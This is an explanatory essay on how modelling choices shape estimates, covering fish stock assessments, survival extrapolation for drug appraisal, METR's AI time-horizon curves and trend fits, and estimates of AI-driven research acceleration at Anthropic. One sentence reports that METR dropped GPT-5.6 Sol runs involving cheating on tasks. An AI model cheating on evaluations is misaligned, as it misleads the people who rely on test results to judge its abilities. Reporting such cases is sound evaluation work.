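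One of those assumptions is the value of τ, a constant that sets how much more the number of recaptured tags varies than it would by chance. A value of 1 allows no extra variation and gives the tags great influence. The documentation of the earlier assessment gave τ as 2, but the software had in effect used 1.02. *2026 WCPO bigeye assessment* (Kim, Teears and colleagues, 2026) shows the estimate after each update to the statistical model. Setting τ to 2 cut it from 32.3% to 15.3%, a slightly larger change than the growth curve made in 2017. (The steps are cumulative, so the drop might have differed elsewhere in the sequence.) Kim and colleagues consider values near 1 indefensible for tagging data, but found no clear guidance on what to use instead. They used 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 for the final advice.

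### Why assessors fix these values

Natural mortality is hard to estimate because fish that die naturally and fish that are caught both disappear from the population. If 67% of a group of fish survive each year, the total death rate is 0.4 per year (since e^(−0.4) = 0.67). Scientists can estimate that total from the ages of sampled fish, but the same total could be 0.2 from fishing and 0.2 from natural causes, or 0.1 from fishing and 0.3 from natural causes.

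The split determines the estimated size of the stock. If fishing and natural deaths occur at constant rates F and M throughout the year, the catch is

C = N × F/(F + M) × (1 − e^(−(F + M))),

where N is the stock at the start of the year. A catch of 1,000 tonnes implies a stock of about 6,100 tonnes if F is 0.2 and about 12,100 if F is 0.1. Tags or an absolute survey of abundance can help to separate the two, but they bring assumptions of their own.

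For the 2017 bigeye assessment, scientists calculated natural mortality outside the main statistical model. The proportion of males in the catch rises with size, which they took as a sign that females die faster once they mature. McKechnie and colleagues also tried estimating natural mortality inside the assessment. The values were close to the fixed ones, yet the estimated spawning stock fell from 38% to 31% of its unfished level with nothing else in the model changed. In 2023, the assessors estimated natural mortality and growth together, but the result was unstable. The 2026 team therefore went back to fixing natural mortality in each run and varied it between runs.

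The stock-recruitment relationship links the number of spawning fish to the number of young they produce. Its key constant is steepness, h: the number of young fish produced when spawners are at 20% of their unfished level, as a share of the number produced at the unfished level. In the form that the bigeye assessment uses, named after Beverton and Holt, a spawning stock at a share s of its unfished level produces

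R/R₀ = 4hs / (1 − h + (5h − 1)s),

where R₀ is the number of young fish at the unfished level.

| Spawning stock, share of unfished level | h = 0.65 | h = 0.80 | h = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| 20% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 45% | 64% | 89% |

At half the unfished level, the three curves differ by only 11 points, and ocean conditions change the number of young tuna by far more than that from year to year. The curves separate clearly only when the stock is badly depleted, which is when managers most need to know which curve is right. McKechnie and colleagues fixed h at 0.8 and also tried 0.65 and 0.95. In their main specification, the spawning stock ranged only from 35% to 40% of its unfished level.

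Scientists can estimate the growth of young fish from length data, because each year's young form a bump in the distribution of lengths that shifts as the fish grow. But growth slows with age and the bumps merge, so lengths alone give little evidence about the oldest fish. The 2014 assessment therefore estimated early growth from lengths and fixed the final length at 184 cm.

Fixed values can depend on one another. The scientists had calculated natural mortality and maturity by length and used the growth curve to convert them to ages, so changing the curve also changed both of them. To separate these effects, McKechnie and colleagues ran the old curve with the new maturity and natural mortality data. The spawning stock rose only from 22% to 23% of its unfished level, so nearly all the difference came from growth itself.

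An analyst can check whether data identify a constant by fixing it at a series of values, refitting everything else each time, and recording the log-likelihood. The result is a likelihood profile. For a single constant, values within about 1.9 of the highest log-likelihood form an approximate 95% interval. If the profile is nearly flat across every plausible value, the data hardly constrain the constant and the analyst needs outside evidence. A sharp peak can still be misleading, because the value at the peak may fit best only by compensating for an error elsewhere in the statistical model, as high fishing mortality compensated for the wrong growth curve.

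AI assessments also contain constants of this kind, such as the 99.5% cap on success in one of METR's alternative curves. METR based the figure loosely on research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. It acknowledges that it did not consider the exact value carefully.

### Survival after a trial ends

Health economists must estimate the unobserved tail of the survival curve whenever a new drug reaches the market before most patients in its trial have died. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges treatments partly by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a score for the patient's health. To calculate this cost, analysts need average survival over a lifetime, but a trial may last only three years, so they fit a curve to those three years and extend it.

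Suppose 80% of patients on a drug are alive after one year and 50% after three. Two standard curves for S(t), the share alive after t years, pass through both points. The Weibull curve is S(t) = e^(−0.223 × t^1.03), and the log-logistic curve is S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/3)^1.26).

| | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after 2 years | 63% | 63% |
| Alive after 10 years | 9% | 18% |
| Alive after 20 years | 1% | 8% |
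| Average survival over 30 years | 4.2 years | 6.1 years |
| Cost per QALY | £40,000 | £17,600 |

The last row assumes that patients on the existing treatment live 2.7 years on average, that the new drug costs £48,000 more, and that each year of life counts as 0.8 QALYs. With the Weibull curve, the gain is 1.5 years, or 1.2 QALYs. With the log-logistic curve, it is 3.4 years, or 2.72 QALYs. If the health service pays up to £30,000 per QALY, it would reject the drug under the Weibull curve and accept it under the log-logistic curve, although the two curves stay within about a percentage point of each other between the first year and the third.

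Enrolling more patients would not help much, because the disagreement is about years that nobody has observed. Under technical guidance written for NICE, analysts should fit several curves and judge them on the plausibility of the extrapolation as well as the fit within the trial. Clinicians' opinions and longer records from similar patients can help. A doctor who has never seen a patient survive ten years with the disease has reason to doubt the log-logistic curve here, even if it fits the trial slightly better.

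METR uses the log-logistic curve too. METR's formula for the probability of success at a task of length t can be rewritten as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), with task length in place of time and success in place of survival. METR's alternatives also include a Weibull curve, which treats failing at a task as equivalent to death. The Weibull curve and METR's standard curve had similar errors on tasks left out of the fit.

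### One curve for 26 AI systems

METR's standard curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replace this assumption with a shape estimated from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. In their first statistical model, the log-odds that system j succeeds at a task of length t are

αⱼ − β f(log₂ t),

where αⱼ is the system's ability and β is a slope common to all the systems. The function f converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and it can rise quickly or slowly but never fall.

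All 26 systems share the same f. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each system, and these did not predict better than the simpler curves. The bend is clear when 26 systems have trouble with the same tasks, but a single system's results are too few and too noisy to reveal it.

Their second statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, which equals f plus a random effect for the task's family and another for the task itself. Repeated runs of the same task may be correlated. To get a success curve, the analyst averages over the random effects.

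Both statistical models have a nearly flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where a task that takes people 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes people 3 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes.

Because of the flat stretch, the ability needed for a tenfold increase in horizon depends on where the increase starts. In an invented example, difficulty rises by 1 unit per doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.2 per doubling. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes 0.66 units of ability, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.32, five times as much. Both jumps have the same height on METR's chart because its scale is logarithmic.

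The success rates differ in the same way. With β = 0.55, a system with a 3-minute horizon passes 41% of 30-minute tasks in this example, so its success rate on those tasks needs to rise only a little for its horizon to reach 30 minutes. A system with a 30-minute horizon passes only 14% of 5-hour tasks.

A flat stretch also magnifies errors in the horizon. If an analyst overestimates a system's ability by half a unit, the estimated horizon is 1.4 times too long where difficulty rises at the normal rate, and 5.7 times too long where it rises at a fifth of that rate.

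This helps explain why some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, while METR found that its own reasonable variants mostly stayed inside. The largest disagreements concern six older AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. METR calculated its intervals assuming the straight-line relationship, so they don't include the extra uncertainty that a flat stretch creates. METR mostly checked recent systems, which have very wide intervals. For the strongest systems, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the common-slope logistic curve, so the two analyses don't conflict much on recent systems.

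The flat stretch may come from the AI systems themselves or from the particular tasks METR wrote. If its tasks of around 3 minutes are unusually hard for AI systems, or those of around 25 minutes unusually easy, the flat stretch could disappear with a new set of tasks. Reanalysing the existing 228 tasks can't show which explanation is right.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that their ability scores αⱼ, stretched to fit METR's scale, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizons do. METR's figures may therefore be a good general measure of ability on these tasks, even where they are poor estimates of the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Readers can use them to rank AI systems with few worries, but a system's success rate on 10-minute tasks is a better guide to whether it can handle tasks of that length.

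### Testing curves on tasks left out

A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well, so analysts compare curves on data they held back. METR used leave-one-family-out cross-validation. For each AI system and each task family, it

1. removed all of the system's runs on that family,
2. fitted the curve to the system's other runs,
3. predicted the success rate on each removed task, and
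4. compared the predictions with what had happened.

It then combined the errors across families. Removing one task at a time would make the test too easy, because the remaining tasks in the same family would be similar enough to reveal the answer.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families into five groups and held out one group at a time for all systems at once. This suits a curve that the systems share, because one system's results on a task also help predict how others will do on it.

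The comparison needs a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best average score to an analyst who predicts the true probabilities. One such rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If a system truly passes 70% of the time, predicting 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while predicting 90% gives 0.25. The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. For the same system, it averages 0.42 for a prediction of 70% and 0.30 for a prediction of 100%, so it rewards overconfidence.

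The log score, another proper scoring rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. METR's standard fit minimises this score, so a few failures on very easy tasks can move its curve a lot.

Nguyen and Fithian add a score that evaluates the estimated horizon directly. For the 50% horizon, a run receives a penalty of 0.5 if the system fails a task shorter than the estimate or passes one longer than it. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for failing a shorter task and 0.2 for passing a longer one. At the true 80% horizon, the system fails 20% of the time and passes 80% of the time, so the two expected penalties are equal (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2), and moving the estimate in either direction raises the average penalty.

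On nearly all these measures, giving every AI system the same slope works better than estimating a slope for each one. METR found the common slope best on both of its scores. Nguyen and Fithian found it better on 11 of 12 combinations of score and weighting, the exception being the score for the 50% horizon with all tasks weighted equally. METR arrived at the common slope by pulling each system's slope towards the average. Predictions kept improving as it pulled harder, until all the slopes were equal, so the differences between individually estimated slopes evidently reflect more noise than real variation.

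METR's headline figures do not use the common slope, which gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12. The common slope also fixes every system's 80% horizon at about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so an analyst who uses it cannot test whether newer systems are becoming more reliable on short tasks relative to their ability on long ones.

Both of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models improve further on the common slope, but most of the gain comes from systems in the middle of the range. For most individual systems, the improvement is too small to distinguish from zero, and only the pooled results are good evidence for the new curves. An analyst assessing one frontier system should check how the candidate models score on that system and its nearest predecessors, because a good average over 26 systems may be a poor guide to performance on the newest.

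### Where the tasks run out

Predictive scores can't reliably distinguish curves that differ only where there are few tasks. Suppose two curves make the same predictions for tasks of up to 16 hours, and a hypothetical suite has ten longer tasks. One curve predicts 45% success on those ten, which is the true rate, and the other predicts 25%. If each task provides one independent result, the wrong curve gets the better Brier score whenever the system passes three or fewer of the ten, which happens 27% of the time. The analyst would need about 100 tasks of that length for the expected difference between the scores to reach two standard errors. Adding hundreds of one-hour tasks wouldn't help distinguish the curves, because both make the same predictions for them.

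The scores contain no information about performance beyond the longest task. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the score for the 50% horizon is the same whether the estimate is 40 hours or 400 hours. METR accordingly describes the right-hand tail of its curve as not meaningfully constrained.

This affects the 71-hour horizon that METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol after dropping the runs with cheating. That figure depends on the assumption that difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of human time at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If it rose twice as fast from there, the same ability would correspond to 46 hours. If it rose at a fifth of the rate, as in the flat-stretch example, the same ability would correspond to about 2,200 hours. All three versions make identical predictions for every task in the suite.

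Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for longer tasks, and think a flat or steep stretch beyond one day is quite plausible. Their spline can show a bend only where there are tasks on both sides of it, so it extrapolates no better than METR's curve. The solution is to collect long tasks with measured human times. Until then, an assessor whose estimate lies beyond the longest tasks can defensibly report that the horizon is probably longer than those tasks, but not how much longer.

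## Trends: start dates, shapes and which AI systems are included

To measure the speed of progress, an analyst has to fit a second curve on top of the first. Once METR has a horizon for each AI system, it plots the logarithm of the horizon against the system's release date and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b × date.

With dates in years, b is the number of doublings per year and the doubling time is 365/b days. The analyst must decide when the line starts, whether it should be straight, and which systems to include. Every choice made in estimating the individual horizons also affects the trend.

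### Where the line starts

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three start dates. The last two columns of the table follow from them by arithmetic.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to go from 12 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 734 days |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 489 days |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 331 days |

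Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of roughly 12 hours. A horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, is 3.74 doublings longer. Counting from the release date, horizons would reach 160 hours around the start of 2027 on the fastest trend and in February 2028 on the slowest.

This forecast depends more on the trend's start date than on the choice of curve for Opus 4.6. If that system's true horizon was 8 hours instead of 12, the forecast date is 52 days later at the fastest rate and 115 days later at the slowest. Switching from the fastest rate to the slowest delays it by 403 days.

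Sampling error doesn't explain the gap. METR's 95% interval for the trend from 2019 is 162 to 223 days, calculated on its older suite of 170 tasks. The interval for the trend from 2023 is 107 to 161 days, calculated on the newer suite of 228 tasks. METR gives no interval for the trend from 2024, which is based on the fewest systems.

The task suite also affects the slope. With a 2023 start, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older systems and raised those of recent ones. The sets of systems behind the two figures also differed slightly. The trend from 2019 hardly changed, but METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it still uses their old horizons. METR enlarged the suite again in November 2026, so the January figures are a better guide to the effect of the start date than to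 the current rate of progress.

There is a case for fitting the trend only to recent systems. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to 2024, around the time that developers began to release reasoning models (AI systems trained to work through a problem before answering) and to rely more on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. If the older systems came from a different process, they are a poor guide to next year's progress. But the growing use of reinforcement learning can also be a reason to expect a slowdown. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts current growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, a doubling time of 110 days, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of developers' computing budgets and they can no longer expand it so quickly.

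An analyst who can't decide which start date to use should show the forecasts from each one side by side. Averaging the three doubling times would give a rate that nobody has argued for.

### When errors in single horizons matter

Much of the criticism of individual horizons applies less to the trend, as its defenders point out. METR's horizons have risen from seconds to many hours, so an error of a factor of two in one of them is small compared with the total rise on a logarithmic axis. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor, such as one caused by how people are timed on the tasks, moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

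The reply is weaker when the errors grow towards the newest systems, or when the trend covers a short period. For a line fitted by least squares, an error of e doublings in the horizon of system i changes the slope by

e × (xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where xᵢ is the system's release date, x̄ is the average date, and the sum covers all the systems. The newest system is furthest from the average date, so it has the most leverage, and the sum at the bottom is small when the dates are close together. The table applies the formula to two hypothetical sets of evenly spaced systems and shows the doubling time after correcting each error.

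| Error in the published horizons | 11 systems over three years, published value 131 days | 5 systems over one year, published value 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| All are twice too long | 131 days | 89 days |
| Only the newest is twice too long | 138 days | 110 days |
| Error grows steadily from none (oldest) to twice too long (newest) | 149 days | 117 days |

Several of the errors in METR's horizons are larger for more capable models, including the slope penalty that METR has since corrected, random errors in the human completion times, and experts' misjudgements of long tasks. The doubling time is therefore more robust than any single recent horizon, but the doubling time since 2024 is much less robust than the one since 2019.

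Test conditions can have the same effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, and later that they were doubling every 4.7 months, which makes the trend 70% steeper. Newer AI systems may have improved faster, but a change in testing alone could produce much of a revision this large. Using the higher of AISI's two token caps steepened the trend by about 60%, which is enough to shorten an 8-month doubling time to 5 months. An analyst could separate the two explanations by fitting the trend to the old set of systems and to the enlarged one, under each cap in turn.

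### The shape of the trend

A straight line on this axis assumes that the horizon always takes the same time to double. The statistician Jonas Moss examined that assumption with METR's results for systems up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. His model, like one of Nguyen and Fithian's, gives each task its own difficulty, but he assumed that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He then fitted four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic curve that bends upwards, a power law (which could bend either way but also bent upwards when fitted), and a curve that levels off.

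All four curves fitted about equally well. Each had a Brier score of 0.067, and their total log scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about 6 points. But their forecasts differed widely: the curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three would eventually pass any horizon.

Curves can agree this well on past data and still diverge quickly afterwards. Suppose one trend is a steady three doublings a year, and another is the same trend plus 0.4 × (t² − 1/3) doublings, where t is the number of years from the middle of a two-year dataset. Within those two years, the curves differ by at most about 20%, far less than the uncertainty in a single horizon. Two years after the data end, they differ by a factor of 11, and after three years by a factor of 77.

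Moss used the trend shapes to estimate when AI systems would reach a horizon of 125 years at 80% success, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming. Giving equal weight to the two upward-bending curves leads to an expected date around April 2031, and the straight line leads to one about 1.7 years later. These dates also depend on the priors, the assumptions about plausible values that a Bayesian analysis starts from. Moss let AI coding assistants choose the priors and judged them reasonable, so anyone repeating the analysis should vary those as well.

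Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019, and that some of the shapes would probably fit the longer record badly. He guessed that the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best. Moss refitted all four shapes to the full record, and the differences in score shrank to about 3 points. However, the early systems added a visible kink that none of the smooth curves followed well. The longer record therefore didn't settle which shape was right, and it reopened the question of when to start the trend.

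The scores may also be a weak test of shape. Moss allows each system's ability to deviate from the trend, as any realistic analysis should. If the analyst holds out only single results, a system's other results still reveal its ability, so the shape of the trend has little effect on the prediction. Holding out entire systems, starting with the newest, tests the shape more directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several candidate curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data it was not fitted to. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of them: Epoch's own Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics tests. This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, but the measures are not independent, because they cover many of the same AI systems and all rely on benchmarks.

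### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Moss raised a separate problem about forecasts at 80% success, which is that an "80% horizon" can mean two things. What he calls the typical horizon is the task length at which an AI system has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. What he calls the marginal horizon is the length at which the system passes 80% of all tasks of that length.

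Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, which are as hard for an AI system as normal tasks of 12 minutes, one hour and five hours. A system with a typical 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1 passes 95%, 80% and 44% of them, respectively. Its typical 80% horizon is one hour, but it passes only 73% of one-hour tasks overall. If tasks of other lengths vary in the same way, its marginal 80% horizon is about 37 minutes. Its typical and marginal 50% horizons are both 4 hours, because the easier and harder tasks balance out at that length.

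In METR's data, Moss found a much larger gap between the typical and marginal horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes. The estimate in METR's original paper was about 15 minutes. The marginal horizon is more useful for predicting success on a task that nobody has examined yet.

Moss had described METR's figure as roughly typical. Kwa disagreed, because METR's fit includes every task of a given length, so its curve already reflects much of the variation in difficulty. Moss accepted that he had been wrong, though he did not think METR's curve was truly marginal either. Another statistician, who works with METR, also preferred the marginal definition, but his own marginal 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's figures, whereas Moss's were far below METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference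 came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. Moss had treated those times as exact, so errors in them looked like real differences in difficulty and widened the spread between tasks. A forecast for 80% success therefore needs to state which definition of the horizon it uses, as well as the trend's start date and shape.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

A claim that progress has sped up compares two trends, one before a break date and one after it. In its 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic, which followed eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR estimated that scores on a benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR considers the past year's progress on benchmarks equal to the progress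 made in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

METR concluded that capabilities were probably improving about twice as fast, but said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, which is a wider range than the confidence interval. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that the estimate also varied by more than its confidence interval across the methods METR tried. The 1.9 estimate depends on at least four choices.

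**The index.** METR used the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Any ratio between two speeds of progress depends on the scale used to measure them. If a time horizon grows from 1 hour to 8 in one year and to 64 in the next, it doubles three times each year, so there is no acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Measured in hours, it grows by 7 in the first year and 56 in the second, so progress is eight times as fast. Results also differ between reputable indices. For the speed-up of 2024, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration starting in April on its own index, and a 40% acceleration starting in October on METR's time horizons.

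An AI system can also look very different on different tests. Anthropic's "Model 2", which is for internal use, scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts that at about a month of progress, but says Model 2 made a big jump on a test of how well AI systems can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that the AECI understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not give the model a broad set of general skills.

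**The break date.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, had already shown how much this choice can matter, using the company's version of the index. According to hugobowne's *Overview* of the card, the slope had increased by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the break date. Anthropic attributed the increase to advances by its human researchers.

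The wide range is easy to reproduce. Anthropic reported soon afterwards, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, that the trend through Opus 4.6 had been about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. Suppose the faster trend leaves the old line τ years before Mythos Preview and runs straight to it. The new slope is then 13.6 + 5.8/τ, and the ratio of slopes is

1 + 0.43/τ.

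The ratio is 1.9 if the break is placed six months before Mythos Preview, 2.7 at three months and 3.6 at two months. It rises because a later break leaves less time for the same jump. Choosing a break date because the chart seems to bend there tends to exaggerate the change, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this because it is calculated as if the date had been fixed in advance.

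METR's break in October 2025 leaves a full year of later data, so one system has less influence. But with only a year of data, a single jump can still be mistaken for a lasting change of speed. If Anthropic's systems had jumped by 5.8 points in April 2026 and otherwise kept to the old rate, their gain over the year would be only 1.4 times the old yearly gain. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced systems over that year would still be about 1.6 times as steep as the old trend, because a jump in the middle of a period tilts the fitted line. That ratio is inside METR's interval. Mistaking a jump for a faster rate would affect forecasts, because a jump adds a few months of progress once, while a faster rate keeps adding more.

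**The baseline period.** METR's overall judgement compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, while the two-year comparison starts in October 2023. If Anthropic's progress sped up in spring 2024, as the frontier did on Epoch's index, the longer baseline includes some slower months and makes the recent acceleration look larger. For example, if growth was 8 points a year until April 2024, 15 from then until October 2025 and 28 since, recent growth is about 1.9 times the rate from April 2024 to October 2025 and 2.1 times the average over the two years from October 2023. According to Infobae, METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

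Estimates of acceleration depend on which AI systems are included. The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it added systems that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Model 2, which finished training in July 2026, Model 3 (August or September) and Model 4 (September or October).

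The case for including internal systems is strong if the question is how fast Anthropic's capabilities are growing, because a company that holds back its best systems will appear to slow down in public data. Internal systems also help to distinguish a single jump from a faster rate of growth. After a single jump, later systems would follow a line parallel to the old trend instead of moving further away from it. thezvi argues that the public systems alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal ones rule this out.

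However, a trend that includes unreleased systems needs consistent dates. Suppose a company usually releases a system three months after training ends, and its index rises by a steady 15 points a year. If the analyst dates old systems by release and the newest by the end of training, the newest will appear 3.75 points above the trend even though the rate of progress hasn't changed. Over a one-year period, that could make progress look about a quarter faster. The analyst should use the same kind of date throughout, or report the results with and without the unreleased systems.

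A rule that counts only record-breaking systems can also exclude relevant evidence. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored lower, so Anthropic left it out when calculating the slope ratio. Its score was only about 1 point above the old trend, which Anthropic considered within the margin of error. Leaving it out is right for measuring the company's best capability, but its score is relevant to whether all of Anthropic's systems were improving faster.

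### Objections to the acceleration estimate

Some critics accept the measured slope but dispute what it means. Before METR's report, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might have caught up. He also thought it might have made an unusually large increase in training compute for Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use. Either would produce a temporary rise. METR's report was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which weakens the second explanation, at least for the year as a whole.

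Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* also attributes much of the public acceleration to catching up. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in research. If the acceleration is a factor of 1.9, AI use would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions hiring as another possible cause and reports that METR's researchers disagreed with one another.

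Naam's main objection is to the benchmarks. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while a projection from index scores gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. These figures are a serious reason not to read 1.9 as the acceleration of useful work, but they are weaker evidence against the estimate itself, because they come from other companies and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

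METR says that the estimate could be too high because the index focuses on checkable tasks, according to the German text of the report reproduced in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate could be too low if METR gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates had risen further, or to evidence that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects. METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

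Outsiders can't resolve these disagreements with the published evidence. Xataka reports that the material Anthropic removed includes estimates of acceleration in training, forecasts for future systems, and the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he promised a separate analysis from the company.

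An outside analyst could run a useful check without the full evidence, using only the index scores, their margins of error and consistent dates for each system. The analyst could move the break date month by month, change the baseline and remove each unreleased system in turn, to see whether the acceleration stays above the level named in Anthropic's safety policy. This would not reveal how the company achieved the acceleration.

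## Varying many choices together

Because modelling choices interact, finding out how far a headline conclusion could change requires varying several of them at once. Three methods do this, each starting from a list of choices that the analyst has already sorted. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and shows all the results. A specification curve ranks those results from lowest to highest, marks the choices behind each one, and tests whether the set as a whole could have arisen by chance. A variance-based analysis measures how much of the spread in results comes from each choice.

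The cost of varying choices together depends on whether they require new tests of the AI system. Trying another curve or weighting rule only means refitting the statistical model, which takes little computing even for a thousand combinations. Changing the scaffold or the token cap means testing the system again. Testing every combination of four such choices with two options each would take 16 rounds, or about $57,000 per AI system if a round costs $3,550, as it would for a set of AISI's cyber tasks. A sensible compromise is to try every combination of the statistical choices but only a few combinations of the choices that require retesting.

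### Running every combination

Steegen et al. (2016) demonstrated multiverse analysis on two studies by other psychologists. Those studies had reported that women's religious and political attitudes change with the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. To prepare the data from the first study, an analyst has to decide which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options), how to predict the next period (two), who counts as single (three), whether to exclude irregular cycles (three), and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two).

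That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Of these, 60 were inconsistent because they used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to predict their next period. Steegen et al. dropped these and analysed the other 120.

The original study had found an effect on religiosity with a p-value of 0.012. Only 7 of the 120 combinations (6%) gave a p-value below 0.05, which is about the rate one would expect on average if there were no effect. The second study was larger and allowed 210 combinations. For four of its outcomes, between 42% and 57% of the combinations gave a significant result.

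When the results split like this, the analyst can look for the choice that divides them. For social attitudes, that choice was how to classify women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was almost always significant if they counted as single, and not significant if they counted as being in a relationship. The best remedy was therefore to ask a clearer question in the next survey. A clearer question would have cut the combinations from 120 to 40 in the first study and from 210 to 70 in the second.

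A multiverse analysis works well when there are a few choices, each with distinct options, and the conclusion is a verdict, because readers can see which combinations reverse it.

### Sixteen horizons for Claude Opus 4.6

METR published a small grid of this kind in March 2026, as part of its check on the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. The grid crosses three choices: the curve, the task set (all tasks or private tasks only), and whether to use SIMEX to correct for noise in the human times. Four curves gave complete results: the standard logistic, a logistic with a 99.5% ceiling on success, a logistic with one slope for all AI systems, and a Weibull. METR also tried LOESS, which averages results locally, but after noise was added some of its fits never crossed 50% and so had no 50% horizon.

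The table gives only the corrected horizons and the percentage by which the correction changed each one, but we can calculate the uncorrected values from these. For the standard curve on all tasks, the correction cut the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes (458 minutes). The uncorrected horizon is therefore 458/0.64 = 716 minutes, or 11 hours 56 minutes. METR's published figure is 11 hours 59 minutes, so rounding the percentages introduces little error.

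| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks, uncorrected | Private tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 56 min | 7 h 38 min | 7 h 12 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with ceiling | 11 h 13 min | 7 h 4 min | 6 h 58 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic with common slope | 8 h 21 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 46 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 7 h 27 min | 5 h 13 min |

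The 16 horizons range from about 5 to 12 hours, with a median of 7 hours 8 minutes. With a capability threshold of 10 hours, three specifications would put Opus 4.6 above it. All three use every task, leave the noise uncorrected and fit a separate slope to Opus 4.6. With a threshold of 5 hours, all 16 would put it above, some only narrowly.

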